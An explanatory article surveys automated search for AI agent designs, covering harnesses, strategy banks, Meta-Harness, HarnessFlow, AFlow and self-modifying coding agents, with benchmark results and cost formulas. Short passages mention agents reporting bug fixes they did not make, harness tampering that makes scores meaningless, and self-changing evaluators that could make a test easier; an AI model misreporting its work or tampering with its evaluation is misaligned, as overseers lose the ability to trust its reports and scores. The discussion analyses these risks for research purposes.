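# Agents that design agents: automated search, strategy banks and human review

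## What is an agent design, and what does it mean for an agent to search for one?

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it read files, run commands, look at the results and try again. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that changing this software but not the model can alter the score on a single benchmark by a factor of six. People wrote the software by hand at first, and mostly still do, but since 2024 researchers have also used other agents to write it. These agents write a new version, test it on a set of tasks and keep it if it does better. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, usually stay the same.

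### The model, the task harness and the evaluation harness

Engineers call the software around a model a harness. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) traces the word from the straps that tie a horse to a cart, through the scripts that programmers use to test code, to its present use in AI. *Harness Engineering* (2026) dates the phrase "harness engineering" to February 2026. "Harness" now refers to two different pieces of software, and readers who confuse them will misread much of the research.

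In *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) built a small bug-fixing agent from 142 lines of Python in four files. One file puts together the text that the model sees at each turn. Another limits the agent to 12 turns and interprets the model's replies. A third contains the tools: a shell, a file viewer, an editor and a "finish" command. The fourth holds the rule for when to stop, which in the starting version accepts any call to finish, even if the agent has changed nothing. Together the four files make up the *task harness*, or agent design: the prompts, tools, memory, control loop and checks through which a model does its work. A model plus its task harness is a *task agent*.

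*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) also counts the stopping rule as part of the harness, and Macedo requires at least one control that works whether or not the model follows its instructions. Code that prevents the agent from exiting would meet this requirement, but a sentence in the prompt asking the model to check its work would not.

The *evaluation harness* is the code that runs the agent, scores it, records the results and, in a search, chooses which version to keep. For the bug-fixing agent, it sets up a clean copy of the repository, runs the agent, and then runs tests the agent never saw. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects, a fix counts only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking any that passed before, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains.

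The two harnesses are easy to confuse because both may run tests, but they do so at different times. If the stopping rule runs the project's own tests during the attempt and one fails, the agent goes back to work. The hidden tests run after the attempt is over and only produce a score. An agent can pass its own check and still fail the hidden tests. It can also report a fix it did not make, so Anthropic separates the outcome, here the final state of the repository, from the *execution trace*, which is the log of prompts, model outputs, tool calls and results.

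A score is informative only while the evaluation harness works as intended. *Harness tampering* is an edit after which runs, scores, records or selections no longer mean what they are supposed to mean. Tampering can be unintentional, so a clumsy edit that breaks the scoring script also counts.

### From hand-built harnesses to searches over programs

Engineers wrote the early harnesses, reading failed runs and patching whatever seemed wrong. Automation began with the prompt. Promptbreeder, for example, used a model to mutate an agent's instructions but left the sequence of steps around them fixed. FunSearch evolved a function inside an otherwise fixed program. Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, proposed searching over the whole agent, written as code. They argued that a general programming language can express any combination of prompts, tools and workflow,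 and that language models already write code well. In their Meta Agent Search, a *meta agent* (an agent that proposes new designs) programs one agent after another. Other papers call this component the proposer, optimiser or evolver. In Meta-Harness, Lee and colleagues later gave the job to a full coding agent with access to the code and traces of earlier attempts. They think this became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents improved.

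Prompts are easier to change than code, but they can't enforce a rule. Shah and Kathrotia tried both kinds of change on the bug-fixing agent. The prompt-only version wrote itself a rule against finishing with an empty or untested change, but nothing enforced it. On 20 bugs from a project outside the search, the number of runs that finished without a proper check rose from three to six (15 to 30 per cent). That increase is too small to conclude that prompt rules backfire, but the written rule was clearly no substitute for a stopping check.

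### The objective

In words, the aim is to find the task harness with which a given model scores best, on average, over the kind of task that matters. Lee and colleagues state the same aim as a formula. Split into two parts, it reads:

$$J(H)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{X}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\mid x,M,H}\big[\,r(\tau,x)\,\big]\Big],\qquad H^{*}=\arg\max_{H}J(H)$$

Here $M$ is the fixed model, $H$ is a harness, $J(H)$ is the expected score of the two together, and $H^{*}$ is the harness with the highest expected score. A task $x$ comes from a distribution $\mathcal{X}$, such as all the bugs that users of some set of projects might report. Running the model inside the harness on that task produces a trace $\tau$, and the function $r$ scores the attempt. If $r$ is 1 when the hidden tests pass and 0 otherwise, the expected score is the share of bugs that the agent fixes. The average is over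 traces as well as tasks because the same agent can fix a bug on one run and fail to fix it on another.

This formula doesn't penalise a harness for spending heavily on every bug. Shah and Kathrotia therefore add the constraints that average token use must stay under a budget and that the harness must pass an *acceptance gate*, a test that a new version has to pass before the search keeps it. Lee and colleagues instead keep a frontier of harnesses, which excludes any harness if another is at least as good on both accuracy and cost and better on at least one.

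Searching for a better $H$ is different from *test-time scaling*, which uses more computation on each task without changing the design. For example, an agent might make several attempts at a bug and submit the most promising one. With the bare 142-line harness, three attempts per bug used about twice as many tokens as one attempt and solved the same number of bugs, two out of 40. Most runs used up their turns re-reading large files, and the extra attempts had the same problem.

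### One cycle of the search

Nobody can calculate the expected score directly, so the search proceeds by trial and error. Each complete version of the task harness it tries is a *candidate*. A round usually has four steps, and an engineer used to make a decision at each one.

In the **diagnosis** step, the evaluation harness runs the current candidate on a set of bugs and saves the traces. An analysis program or the meta agent then looks for recurring failures, whereas an engineer used to read the logs and decide which failure deserved attention. This step also has to separate faults in the candidate's harness from limits of the model. If the model works out the right fix but the editing tool rejects its format, the fault is in the harness. If every tool works but every retry still gets the logic wrong, Shah and Kathrotia advise against editing the harness. Two runs can both time out for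 different reasons, and *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) groups failures only when they match in what the grader rejected, how the agent's behaviour contributed, and which general habit lay behind it.

**Propose.** The meta agent writes an edit. For the bug-fixing agent, one edit replaced the permissive stopping rule with a check that keeps the agent from finishing unless it has changed something, the edited files compile, and a test run after the edit succeeds. Self-Harness attaches to each proposal a short record of the failure it targets, the part it changes, the expected effect and what might break. Engineers relied on hunches for this step, and Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* still recommends starting a new agent with developer instinct and daily use, then adding formal evaluation later.

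**Test.** The new candidate tries to fix the same bugs as the old one, and usually others that the meta agent has not seen. Before teams had such test suites, a developer would use the new version for a while and judge whether it had improved.

**Keep or discard.** The acceptance gate compares the two versions. In Self-Harness, let $\Delta_{1}$ be the change in the number of tasks passed among those the meta agent learned from, and $\Delta_{2}$ the change among those it did not see. The gate accepts an edit only if

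$$\Delta_{1}\ge 0,\qquad \Delta_{2}\ge 0,\qquad \max(\Delta_{1},\Delta_{2})>0$$

An edit that gains ten tasks in one group and loses one in the other therefore fails. Shah and Kathrotia report a rejected edit in which their meta agent raised the turn limit from 12 to 18. The change helped on the bugs that had prompted it, but accuracy fell on the other bugs and token use exceeded the budget. A reviewer would once have decided whether to merge that change, and might have considered only the improvement on the first set of bugs.

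Gates can reject many proposals. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes an eight-day search that accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites. In *AutoQResearch* (2026), which searched for better ways to run quantum optimisation, a fixed program kept nine of 17 proposals and reverted eight without human involvement. People had still chosen the tasks, the metric and the acceptance rule. In a search like this, people apply their judgement during the set-up, before they have seen any candidates.

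A search often keeps the candidates it rejects. An *archive* stores past candidates with their code and scores, and sometimes their traces, so that later proposals can build on them. A *strategy bank* holds lessons, skills, code patches or whole designs for reuse in later runs. The library of *Strategist* (2026), for example, contains 1,865 strategy blueprints. A strategy bank is also called a "policy bank", where "policy" has its technical sense of a way of acting. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, uses "policy" for the behaviour that a model and its surrounding software produce together. In *PolicyBank*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026) instead use the word for an organisation's rules, and their bank is a memory that helps agents interpret their employer's authorisation requirements.

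### Search set, validation set and held-out test set

When a search tries many candidates on few tasks, the top score will overstate how good the winner is. Suppose 60 candidates, about the number in a typical Meta-Harness run, each have a 40 per cent chance of fixing any given bug. If each is tested once on 12 bugs and the results are independent, there is about a 97 per cent chance that at least one candidate fixes eight or more. The winner would then score at least 67 per cent, even though its true rate is 40 per cent.

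Researchers therefore split the tasks into separate groups. Results on the *search set* guide the proposals. The meta agent does not see the *validation set*, but the acceptance gate uses it, so it still influences which candidates are kept. Researchers use the *held-out test set* only for the final measurement and base no decisions on it. Papers use these names differently, so the label on a column of results can mislead.

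| Work | Search set | Validation set | Held-out test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and Kathrotia, bug fixing | 12 tasks, under the name "development" | 8 tasks | 40 tasks, half from a different project |
| Zhang and colleagues, Self-Harness on SWE-bench Verified | 67 tasks, under the name "held-in" | 33 tasks, under the name "held-out" | None |
| Hu and colleagues, visual logic puzzles | 20 tasks, under the name "validation" | None | 60 tasks |

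The Self-Harness row matters most because the Self-Harness gate rejects any edit that lowers the score on the "held-out" tasks, so an improvement on those tasks is partly due to selection. Such an improvement is stronger evidence than a gain on the search set, but weaker than a gain on tasks that were not used to make any decision.

The bug-fixing agent's test set was clean but small, with only 40 bugs. After three accepted edits, the agent solved 16 of them, up from two. That improvement is too large to put down to luck, but a standard margin of error puts the agent's solve rate anywhere from roughly 25 to 55 per cent. The starting harness was also so bare that there was a lot to gain.

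### Who writes the edits, and what they can change

In Meta-Harness, the meta agent is separate from the task agent. The meta agent, a coding agent called Claude Code, writes harnesses for other models, and its own harness does not change. This lets a strong model write the harness for a weak one.

Self-Harness has no outside designer, because the model that fixes the bugs also proposes edits to its own task harness. Zhang and colleagues argue that models fail in different ways, and that a stronger helper may be expensive, ill-suited to those failures or, for the best models, unavailable. Shah and Kathrotia conclude that this arrangement works when the model is already a capable coder, but that smaller models still need outside help. An agent that edits its own code is a *self-modifying agent*. Self-Harness limits the edits to certain settings, whereas the Self-Improving Coding Agent of 2025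 could edit its entire codebase, and its best version became the next meta agent. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) credits the Self-Improving Coding Agent as the first coding agent to completely remove the division between meta agent and task agent.

Even an agent that rewrites itself may follow a fixed procedure for deciding what to rewrite. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a self-modifying coding agent, a handwritten step reads past results and produces the instruction for the next edit. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that procedure editable too, by putting the task agent and the meta agent into one program that can change any part of itself. It did so because an agent that improves at a task does not always improve at editing itself. Getting better at fixing bugs probably also makes an agent better at modifying its own code, but getting better at writing poetry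 does not.

Even there, some things stayed fixed, including the model, the evaluation protocol and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing which candidate to build on. According to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a few newer systems also change the evaluator as the agent improves. The function $r$ in the objective then changes too, so a rising score could mean a better agent or an easier test.

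## How does a coding agent search for better agent designs?

Automated searches for agent designs differ mainly in how they choose which earlier candidate to build on and how much the meta agent can read about past attempts. The first searches over whole agents put every past design and its score into one long prompt. Later methods either use an explicit rule to choose the starting candidate or let a coding agent look through the old code and logs. The logs seem to matter most, although the evidence for this comes mainly from one experiment.

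### Meta Agent Search

Hu and colleagues gave their meta agent a framework of fewer than 100 lines of Python, with functions for calling a language model and formatting prompts. To create an agent, the meta agent writes one function, "forward", which takes a task and returns an answer. The function can contain any number of model calls. In one simple example, one call answers the question, a second criticises the answer, and the two steps repeat until the second call approves the answer or five rounds have passed.

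A search starts with an archive of well-known hand-designed agents. In each round, the meta agent receives the whole archive, with code and scores, and a request for an interesting new design. It writes out its reasoning, a name for the new agent and the code, then reviews its proposal twice. In the first review, it compares the design with those in the archive and replaces it if it is too similar. In the second, it mostly checks for coding errors, using a list of typical mistakes that Hu and colleagues compiled. The evaluation harness then runs the new agent on the search set. If the code crashes, the meta agent reads the error message and tries to fix the code, up to five times. The new agent then joins the archive with its score, even if the score is poor. The searches ran for 25 or 30 rounds.

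Poor designs stay in the archive because a later design may reuse part of them. In the search on visual logic puzzles, the best agent refined its answers with a complex feedback system. The parts of this system had appeared separately in rounds 5, 11 and 12, and none had raised the score much at the time.

In these experiments, GPT-4 wrote the agents, which then ran on the cheaper GPT-3.5. On a reading-comprehension benchmark, the discovered agent scored 79.4, against 65.8 for the best of seven hand-designed agents. On maths problems in several languages, it solved 53.4 per cent, against 39.0 for the best hand-designed agent. A method that could change only the prompt scored 69.1 and 30.6 on these benchmarks, which supports the case for searching over code. On graduate-level science and a mixed set of school and university subjects, the gains were only three or four points and the confidence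 intervals overlapped. Hu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 didn't know enough to answer those questions, in which case no harness could have helped much.

On the visual puzzles, the top discovered agent solved 13.7 per cent and the best hand-designed one solved 8.0 per cent. The 13.7 is probably a little high, because Hu and colleagues picked their top agents by their scores on the test puzzles. All of these results are now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-3.5 is long obsolete and the benchmarks consisted of single-step questions, which are much simpler than fixing a bug in a large repository.

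### Does the archive help?

The meta agent in this method sees more designs every round. In *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025) tested whether this improves its proposals by repeating the search with different parts of the archive in the prompt. They used GPT-4o as the meta agent and GPT-3.5 for the task agents, and ran each version three times on four of the original benchmarks. One version showed the meta agent every earlier design, as Hu and colleagues had done. Another showed it only the seven hand-designed agents from the start, so its proposals didn't build on earlier ones. A third showed it the seven designs with the highest scores so far.

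| What the meta agent saw | Best design, average score on the search set | The same design on the held-out test set |
|---|---|---|
| Every earlier design | 55.0 | 52.2 |
| Only the seven starting designs | 60.0 | 55.9 |
| The seven best designs so far | 60.3 | 55.2 |

All three versions found agents that beat the best starting agent, which averaged 49.0 on the held-out test. The version that showed the meta agent the full archive did worst. The gap was widest in maths, where that version scored 41.2 on the test and the other two scored 51.8 and 53.5.

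El and colleagues conclude that a meta agent should see a selection of the best past designs. The meta agent that did so scored slightly higher on the search set, but the one that ignored its past proposals scored slightly higher on the held-out tasks. With three runs per version, neither difference is strong evidence. The study gives good reason to avoid showing the meta agent the whole archive, at least with models of that generation, but it doesn't establish that a selected archive is better than none.

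Selection also made the designs more alike in which questions they got right. This matters if a team wants to keep several designs and send each question to the one that suits it best. The meta agent that saw only the starting designs produced a slightly more varied set than the one that saw the best seven, and its agents were cheaper to run.

### Tree search over workflows

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024) argued in *AFlow* that an ever-longer list of past designs is a poor guide for a language model, because useful information gets lost as the prompt grows. They instead used a form of Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. Such a program grows a tree of possible moves and spends most of its effort on the promising branches, while occasionally trying neglected ones. In AFlow, each point in the tree is a complete workflow, meaning a program that makes a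 series of model calls, and each branch leads to a revised version of it.

Before searching, AFlow sets aside 20 per cent of the tasks to guide the search and reserves the other 80 per cent for the final test. It runs a blank starting workflow five times on the smaller group and keeps the tasks whose scores vary most, because a task that every attempt gets right, or every attempt gets wrong, would do little to distinguish a good workflow from a bad one.

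Each round then begins by drawing a parent, the workflow to revise, at random from the highest-scoring workflows and the blank one. The draw splits one-fifth of its weight equally among these candidates and the other four-fifths according to score. The blank workflow is always a candidate, so the search can start afresh if it gets stuck. A language model then receives the parent, a list of the changes that earlier rounds made to it and whether each one helped, and a log of the parent's answers beside the correct ones. The model writes a revision, the evaluation harness runs the revision several times, and the result goes into the parent's list for use in later rounds that revise the same parent.

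In AFlow, the model mostly rewrites prompts and rearranges seven ready-made operations, such as "review and revise" or "take several answers and combine them". It can't change the choice of language model, the output format or the setting that controls randomness. Zhang and colleagues report that, on six benchmarks of question answering, maths and short programming problems, AFlow beat hand-designed workflows by 5.7 per cent on average and earlier automated methods by 19.5 per cent. *HierFlow* (2026) continues this line of work by dividing a problem into subtasks, running a small tree search for each, and passing feedback from those searches up to the level that made the division.

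### HarnessFlow: a rule picks the parent, an agent makes the edit

AFlow's operations suit questions that a model can answer in a few calls. An agent that books flights or fixes bugs also needs tools, a memory and a rule for when to stop, which AFlow cannot design. *HarnessFlow* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps AFlow's search tree but makes each node a complete codebase. AFlow wrote each revision with a single model call, whereas *HarnessFlow* uses a coding agent that can run the harness, read its traces and edit several files together.

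The coding agent doesn't choose its starting point. A formula does that, after narrowing the choice to the five highest-scoring candidates. With the settings that Hong and colleagues used, the probability of choosing candidate $i$ is:

$$\pi(i)=(1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{e^{q_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{q_j/\tau}}\;+\;\varepsilon\,\frac{1/(1+d_i)}{\sum_j 1/(1+d_j)}$$

Here $q_i$ is the candidate's score and $d_i$ is the number of revisions the search has made directly from it. The first term favours high scores, and the second favours candidates that the search has rarely revised. The constant $\varepsilon$, set to 0.35, divides the weight between them. HarnessFlow raises $\tau$ when the scores are noisy, so that a small lead in score counts for less.

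Suppose there are only two candidates, one that scores 75 per cent and already has three revisions, and another that scores 70 per cent and has none. With $\tau$ at 0.05, the first term alone would give the higher-scoring candidate a 73 per cent chance of selection. The full formula lowers that to about 55 per cent, so the other candidate is selected almost as often.

This trade-off is known as the bandit problem, after a gambler who must choose between the slot machine that has paid best and one with an unknown payout. BOAD, a search method for software-engineering agents, treats each candidate sub-agent as a slot machine whose reward depends on how much the sub-agent helps when it works with the others.

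Once HarnessFlow has picked the parent, the coding agent decides what to change. It can read the code, scores and traces of every candidate in the archive, including those on other branches, and can copy from a small library of reusable components. In the search on SWE-bench Verified, the winner was the tenth attempt, which descended from attempts 2, 4 and 8. Along this line, the coding agent added a way to look through the repository's history, a fix for mismatched Python versions, a tool for looking up functions by name, and a step that shrinks oversized patches. None of these four attempts was a revision of the one just before it, so a search that always revised its latest candidate would not have produced this line.

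Hong and colleagues allowed 15 attempts per benchmark and ran every candidate five times on about 100 tasks. The coding agent reads the traces from these tasks, so they serve as a search set, although the paper calls them a validation set. The final test used about 200 unseen tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 67.6 to 79.2 per cent on the search tasks and from 67.1 to 75.4 per cent on the unseen ones. Across all six benchmarks, the final designs averaged 69.5 on unseen tasks, compared with 58.6 for the starting harnesses and 64.8 for OpenAI's Codex, the best of four hand-built agents. All of them used the same model, GPT-5.4-mini.

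The formula itself seems to have contributed to this. On three of the benchmarks, the average was 79.3 with the mixed rule, 73.9 with a rule that used only scores and 73.7 with one that used only the number of revisions. However, the margins of error come from running each finished harness five times, so they don't show how much the result would change if someone repeated the whole search. With only 15 attempts, one lucky proposal could account for several points.

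### Meta-Harness: the agent reads the whole record

In Meta-Harness, Lee and colleagues have no formula for choosing a parent. They leave that decision to the coding agent, along with the diagnosis and the edit, and they give it access to everything that earlier candidates produced. The search runs as follows:

1. The evaluation harness scores a few starting harnesses and saves the code, scores and execution traces of each in a separate folder.
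2. The meta agent, Claude Code running the model Opus 4.6, searches these folders with ordinary command-line tools and opens whichever files it wants.
3. It writes one or more new harnesses, each of them a single Python file.
4. A short test checks that each file loads and works on a few examples. A candidate that fails goes no further.
5. The evaluation harness scores the remaining candidates on the search set and saves a new folder for each.
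6. After a fixed number of rounds, the search returns the candidates with the best combinations of accuracy and cost. Only these run on the final test.

A typical search tries about 60 candidates in 20 rounds and takes a few hours, but the text-classification search produced 40 candidates and the maths search 109. One evaluation can generate up to 10 million tokens of logs, whereas the earlier methods that Lee and colleagues surveyed worked with 100 to 30,000 tokens per step. Ten million tokens is far more than a model can take in at once, so the meta agent has to choose what to read. In a search on command-line tasks, it opened a median of 82 files per round. About 41 per cent of them contained code and 40 per cent contained traces, while only 6 per cent were score summaries.

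People still write the meta agent's instructions, which cover the folder layout, the files it may change and the format of its output. Lee and colleagues found that improving these instructions made more difference than adding rounds or candidates, and they suggest running several short trial searches to get the instructions right. They advise against prescribing how the agent should diagnose failures.

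### Why raw traces help

Lee and colleagues ran the text-classification search with different amounts of information to find out which part of the record mattered. In every version the meta agent could see the code and scores of earlier candidates. With only this information, the median candidate had an accuracy of 34.6 per cent and the best had 41.3 per cent. When summaries written by a language model were added, the median was 34.9 per cent and the best 38.7 per cent. With the full traces, the median was 50.0 per cent and the best 56.7 per cent, so the median candidate from this search beat the best from either of the others. These are all scores on the search set, and the experiment covers only one kind of task and one meta agent.

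Lee and colleagues also had the model make independent proposals from the starting point, without search. The median was 34.0 per cent and the best was 44.2 per cent, so a meta agent that could study all its earlier code and scores did about as well as one that couldn't see any of its earlier work. El and colleagues found something similar with much older models. An archive of designs and scores may contain too little information to help a meta agent improve on a fresh attempt.

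The score of a failed run doesn't show what went wrong, and in a long task the cause may lie many steps before the failure. Lee and colleagues give an example from TerminalBench-2, a benchmark of 89 difficult command-line tasks. They started with a hand-built harness called Terminus-KIRA, which responds to the agent's first attempt to finish with a checklist and accepts the second. But if the agent ran a command to check its work in between, the harness no longer counted the first attempt and presented the checklist again. Some agents that had effectively solved a task then spent 30 to 60 steps in this loop. A summary of such a run might mention that the agent ran out of time but omit the loop, because whoever writes it has to decide what to leave out before knowing what the meta agent will need.

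The log of that search also shows that a sensible diagnosis often leads to a worse harness. The search started from Terminus-KIRA, which scored 64.4 per cent. In the first round the meta agent noticed stray terminal markers in the text that the model was reading and removed them. In the second it also simplified the rule for finishing. Both candidates included a new prompt that told the agent to clean up after itself, and both did worse, at 58.9 and 57.8 per cent. The meta agent noticed that they shared this prompt and concluded that it was causing agents to delete things they still needed. It went back to the old prompt but kept the removal of the markers. That candidate scored 63.3 per cent, which fits the diagnosis but is slightly below the starting score.

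The next three rounds failed too. In one, the meta agent fixed the checklist bug directly by deleting the two lines of code that caused it, but the score still went down. The meta agent got better ideas about what to try from the traces, but it still needed the evaluation to find out which ideas worked.

### One discovered design

After six failures the meta agent wrote that changes to the prompt and the finishing rule were too risky, and that it would add something new and leave the rest alone. The result was the best candidate of the search. Before the model takes its first turn, the new harness runs a single shell command that collects some basic facts about the machine:

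- the current directory and up to 20 of the files in the main application folder
- the programming languages installed, with their versions
- the package managers and the amount of memory available

The harness adds this to the opening prompt as an "environment snapshot". If the command fails or takes longer than 15 seconds, the agent continues without the snapshot. The addition is about 80 lines of code.

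Agents usually spend their first two to four turns finding these things out. That matters little on an easy task, but it can matter when turns are limited or when an early wrong guess about the available software spoils the later work. The new harness did better than Terminus-KIRA on seven of the 89 tasks. Most of these needed specialised software, such as bioinformatics libraries or a chess engine, that an agent couldn't assume was available. An experienced engineer would probably find the idea obvious, and it is easy to read and check, which is an advantage of searching over code.

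With Opus 4.6, the final harness passed 76.4 per cent of the tasks, compared with 74.7 per cent for Terminus-KIRA on the public leaderboard. Terminus-KIRA's leaderboard score is ten points higher than its score in the search log, so the log's scores aren't comparable with the final ones. The harness ranked second among agents using Opus 4.6, behind ForgeCode at 81.8 per cent, but Lee and colleagues couldn't reproduce ForgeCode's result from its public code. With the smaller Haiku 4.5, the harness scored 37.6 per cent and ranked first, two points ahead of the next agent.

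Lee and colleagues searched for designs and measured these scores on the same 89 tasks, so the scores are not from a held-out test. They argue that the benchmark is too small and expensive to split, and that other teams also tune their agents on it. They inspected the code for references to particular tasks, which would catch a hard-coded answer but not a design that happens to suit these 89 tasks better than similar ones. With Opus 4.6, the lead over Terminus-KIRA is one or two tasks.

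### Text classification and mathematics

The other two Meta-Harness experiments did use separate tasks for the final measurement. In the text classification experiment, a model sees labelled examples one at a time, stores what it needs in memory and then labels new ones. Lee and colleagues used three datasets, which involve predicting criminal charges from case descriptions, diseases from symptoms, and the ingredients of a chemical reaction from its product. The chosen harness averaged 48.6 per cent on the held-out test. ACE, a hand-designed method that builds up written advice from experience, averaged 40.9 per cent and put more than four times as much text into the prompt.

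Most of the gain came from the legal dataset, where accuracy rose from 29 to 45 per cent. On the chemistry dataset the discovered harness scored 14 per cent, slightly below ACE's 16. The harness uses a simple prompt that lists all the possible labels, gives one relevant example of each, and then sets very similar examples with different labels side by side. The legal dataset has 215 criminal charges to choose from, so including the whole list and these similar examples probably helps a great deal. Lee and colleagues also tested the harness on nine other classification datasets that were not used in the search, where it averaged 73.1 per cent and ACE averaged 70.2.

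For mathematics, the search looked for a good way to retrieve worked examples from a collection of more than 500,000 solved problems. The winning harness uses keywords to sort each new problem into combinatorics, geometry, number theory or everything else, and retrieves examples differently for each. For a geometry problem, it fetches one difficult reference problem and the two closest matches. The meta agent made this harness by merging two lines of candidates, one with a better method for geometry and the other for combinatorics. HarnessFlow's tree, by contrast, records a single parent for every candidate, and Hong and colleagues leave a search that combines branches to future work.

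Lee and colleagues tested the discovered harness on 200 new problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, using five models. Average accuracy was 4.7 points higher than with no retrieval. They describe all five models as held out, but they used one of them, GPT-OSS-20B, to select the harness. The finding holds without that model, since the other four gained about five points on average. Simpler retrieval methods captured most of the benefit, however, and the 40 rounds of search added comparatively little. A standard keyword search came within 1.3 points of the discovered harness, and a search that matches problems by meaning and returns five examples came within about 0.7. These methods still depend on choosing the examples well. Random examples lowered accuracy by four to six points on two of the models, and retrieving only the closest match by meaning raised it by just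 0.3 points on average.

Hong and colleagues have since used Meta-Harness as a baseline for HarnessFlow, running both on their six benchmarks with the same coding agent, starting harnesses and budget of 15 attempts. HarnessFlow averaged 69.5 per cent on the unseen tasks and Meta-Harness averaged 65.5. The component library explains only part of HarnessFlow's lead. On three of the benchmarks, HarnessFlow averaged 65.0 with the library and 63.4 without it, while Meta-Harness averaged 60.5. This suggests that even a coding agent with full access to the record benefits from a rule that sends it back to neglected candidates. But Hong and colleagues were testing their own method, and they gave Meta-Harness about a quarter of its usual number of candidates.

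### When does a search pay for itself?

A search costs money before it produces anything, and the agent it finds may cost more to run than the one it replaces. El and colleagues worked out how many questions an agent has to answer before the search becomes worthwhile, judged by the cost of each correct answer. Suppose the old agent costs $c$ per question and answers a share $a$ of them correctly, the new one costs $c'$ and answers a share $a'$ correctly, and the search cost $F$. Setting the two costs per correct answer equal and solving for the number of questions gives:

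$$n^{*}=\frac{F}{a'\,\dfrac{c}{a}-c'}$$

If the old agent costs 3 cents per question and gets 60 per cent right, each correct answer costs 5 cents. If a $300 search then found an agent that gets 70 per cent right at 3.2 cents per question, it would take 100,000 questions to recover the $300. If the new agent cost 3.5 cents or more per question, the search would never pay for itself, because each correct answer would cost at least as much as before.

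With real agents, El and colleagues found that the search paid for itself after about 15,000 questions on two of their four benchmarks, reading comprehension and the mixed set of subjects, but only when the meta agent ignored its earlier proposals. In every other case the search never paid for itself. The discovered agents cost more per question than the hand-designed ones, and showing the meta agent the full archive added to the expense because the growing prompt made each new proposal cost more.

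Searches have become more capable since then, and some of the designs they find are cheaper to run as well as more accurate. Hong and colleagues give the cost per task before and after the search, but their figures leave out the cost of the search itself. On four of their six benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, each success costs less with the new harness than with the starting one, so the search would eventually pay for itself. On the other two, a customer-service benchmark and a set of hard programming problems, each success costs more, so by this measure the search would never pay for itself.

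Search costs vary widely. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) reports that an AFlow search of up to 20 rounds cost about $44. A HarnessFlow search on SWE-bench Verified makes up to 8,000 attempts at fixing a bug. At roughly 18 cents each, 8,000 attempts would cost more than $1,400, excluding the coding agent's own fees. By the formula above, the new harness would have to work on about 45,000 bugs to recover that cost.

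This calculation counts only the fee for producing a wrong answer as its cost. That is reasonable if a program can check each answer cheaply and try again, and El and colleagues say their analysis suits such cases best. It is much less reasonable for bugs, because a developer's time is worth far more than 18 cents. A company that currently pays someone to deal with every bug the agent can't fix might recover the cost of the search within a few hundred bugs.

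## What changes when an agent rewrites its own code?

In a Meta-Harness search, the meta agent's own harness never changes, even as the harnesses it writes improve. A self-modifying agent rewrites its own code, so one improvement may help it make the next. If a bug-fixing agent gives itself a better file editor, it can use that editor the next time it rewrites itself. Researchers hope that such gains will build on one another, and there is some evidence that they do in coding, but none of these systems has yet shown progress that speeds up over time.

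### From proof to testing

The idea goes back to the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. It is a theoretical program that can rewrite its own code, including the part that looks for improvements. As *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) explains, it makes a change only after a proof searcher has proved that the change raises expected utility, meaning the average value of its results by some chosen measure. To replace its current program $p$ with a new program $p'$, the machine first has to prove that

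$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid p']>\mathbb{E}[U\mid p]$$

where $U$ is the utility.

In practice, nobody can prove that a code change will improve an agent built on a language model. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool for running tests, which seems obviously useful to a coding agent. But a tool that suits one set-up may confuse the agent in another, and its value also depends on the model's training. Current systems therefore run the new version on a set of tasks and score the results.

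A test gives much weaker assurance than a proof. If an agent solves half of 60 tasks, its true success rate could easily be anywhere from about 37 to 63 per cent, so a search will sometimes keep a harmful edit or throw away a good one. The result also may not hold for other kinds of task.

### The Self-Taught Optimizer, Gödel Agent and POLARIS

By 2024, researchers had built systems that used a language model to rewrite themselves. The Self-Taught Optimizer had a meta agent write solutions to problems, then used the quality of those solutions to decide how to update that agent. While running, Gödel Agent could edit both the code that solved its tasks and the logic that decided what to edit. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, point out that neither was a general coding agent. The Self-Taught Optimizer worked only on algorithmic problems, such as finding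 true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. Gödel Agent had special tools that reached only small parts of its own code, and its developers tested it on maths, science and reading questions.

Gödel Agent also needs a model that can handle a lot of text, because it keeps 20 examples and its last ten steps in memory. *POLARIS* (Kakade, Srivastava and Karande, 2026) tested it on a small model with 7 billion parameters, where it kept running out of memory. Cutting the stored history to three messages reduced the crashes, but the agent then repeated itself and made up tool calls.

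Their own system, POLARIS, condenses a few failures into one or two general strategies and turns each strategy into a small code patch. Kakade and colleagues report gains with the same small model on four benchmarks. However, POLARIS adopts a patch if the code runs, and only measures its effect on performance in the next round. In the paper's printed example, the new code prompts the model to check each step of a maths solution and adds a note if a step is invalid, but still returns the original answer. The patch would pass the check, but it adds model calls and can't correct any answers.

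### A Self-Improving Coding Agent

Robeyns and colleagues started with a fairly complete coding agent and let it edit its entire codebase. In each round, the best version so far reads the archive, picks an improvement and writes the next version. "Best" takes account of cost and speed as well as accuracy:

$$U=0.5\,s+0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{c}{10}\right)\right)+0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{t}{300}\right)\right)$$

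Here $s$ is the benchmark score from 0 to 1, $c$ is the cost per problem in dollars and $t$ is the time in seconds. A ten-point rise in accuracy is worth as much as saving $2 or one minute per problem. If the agent runs out of time on a problem, it gets half the usual value.

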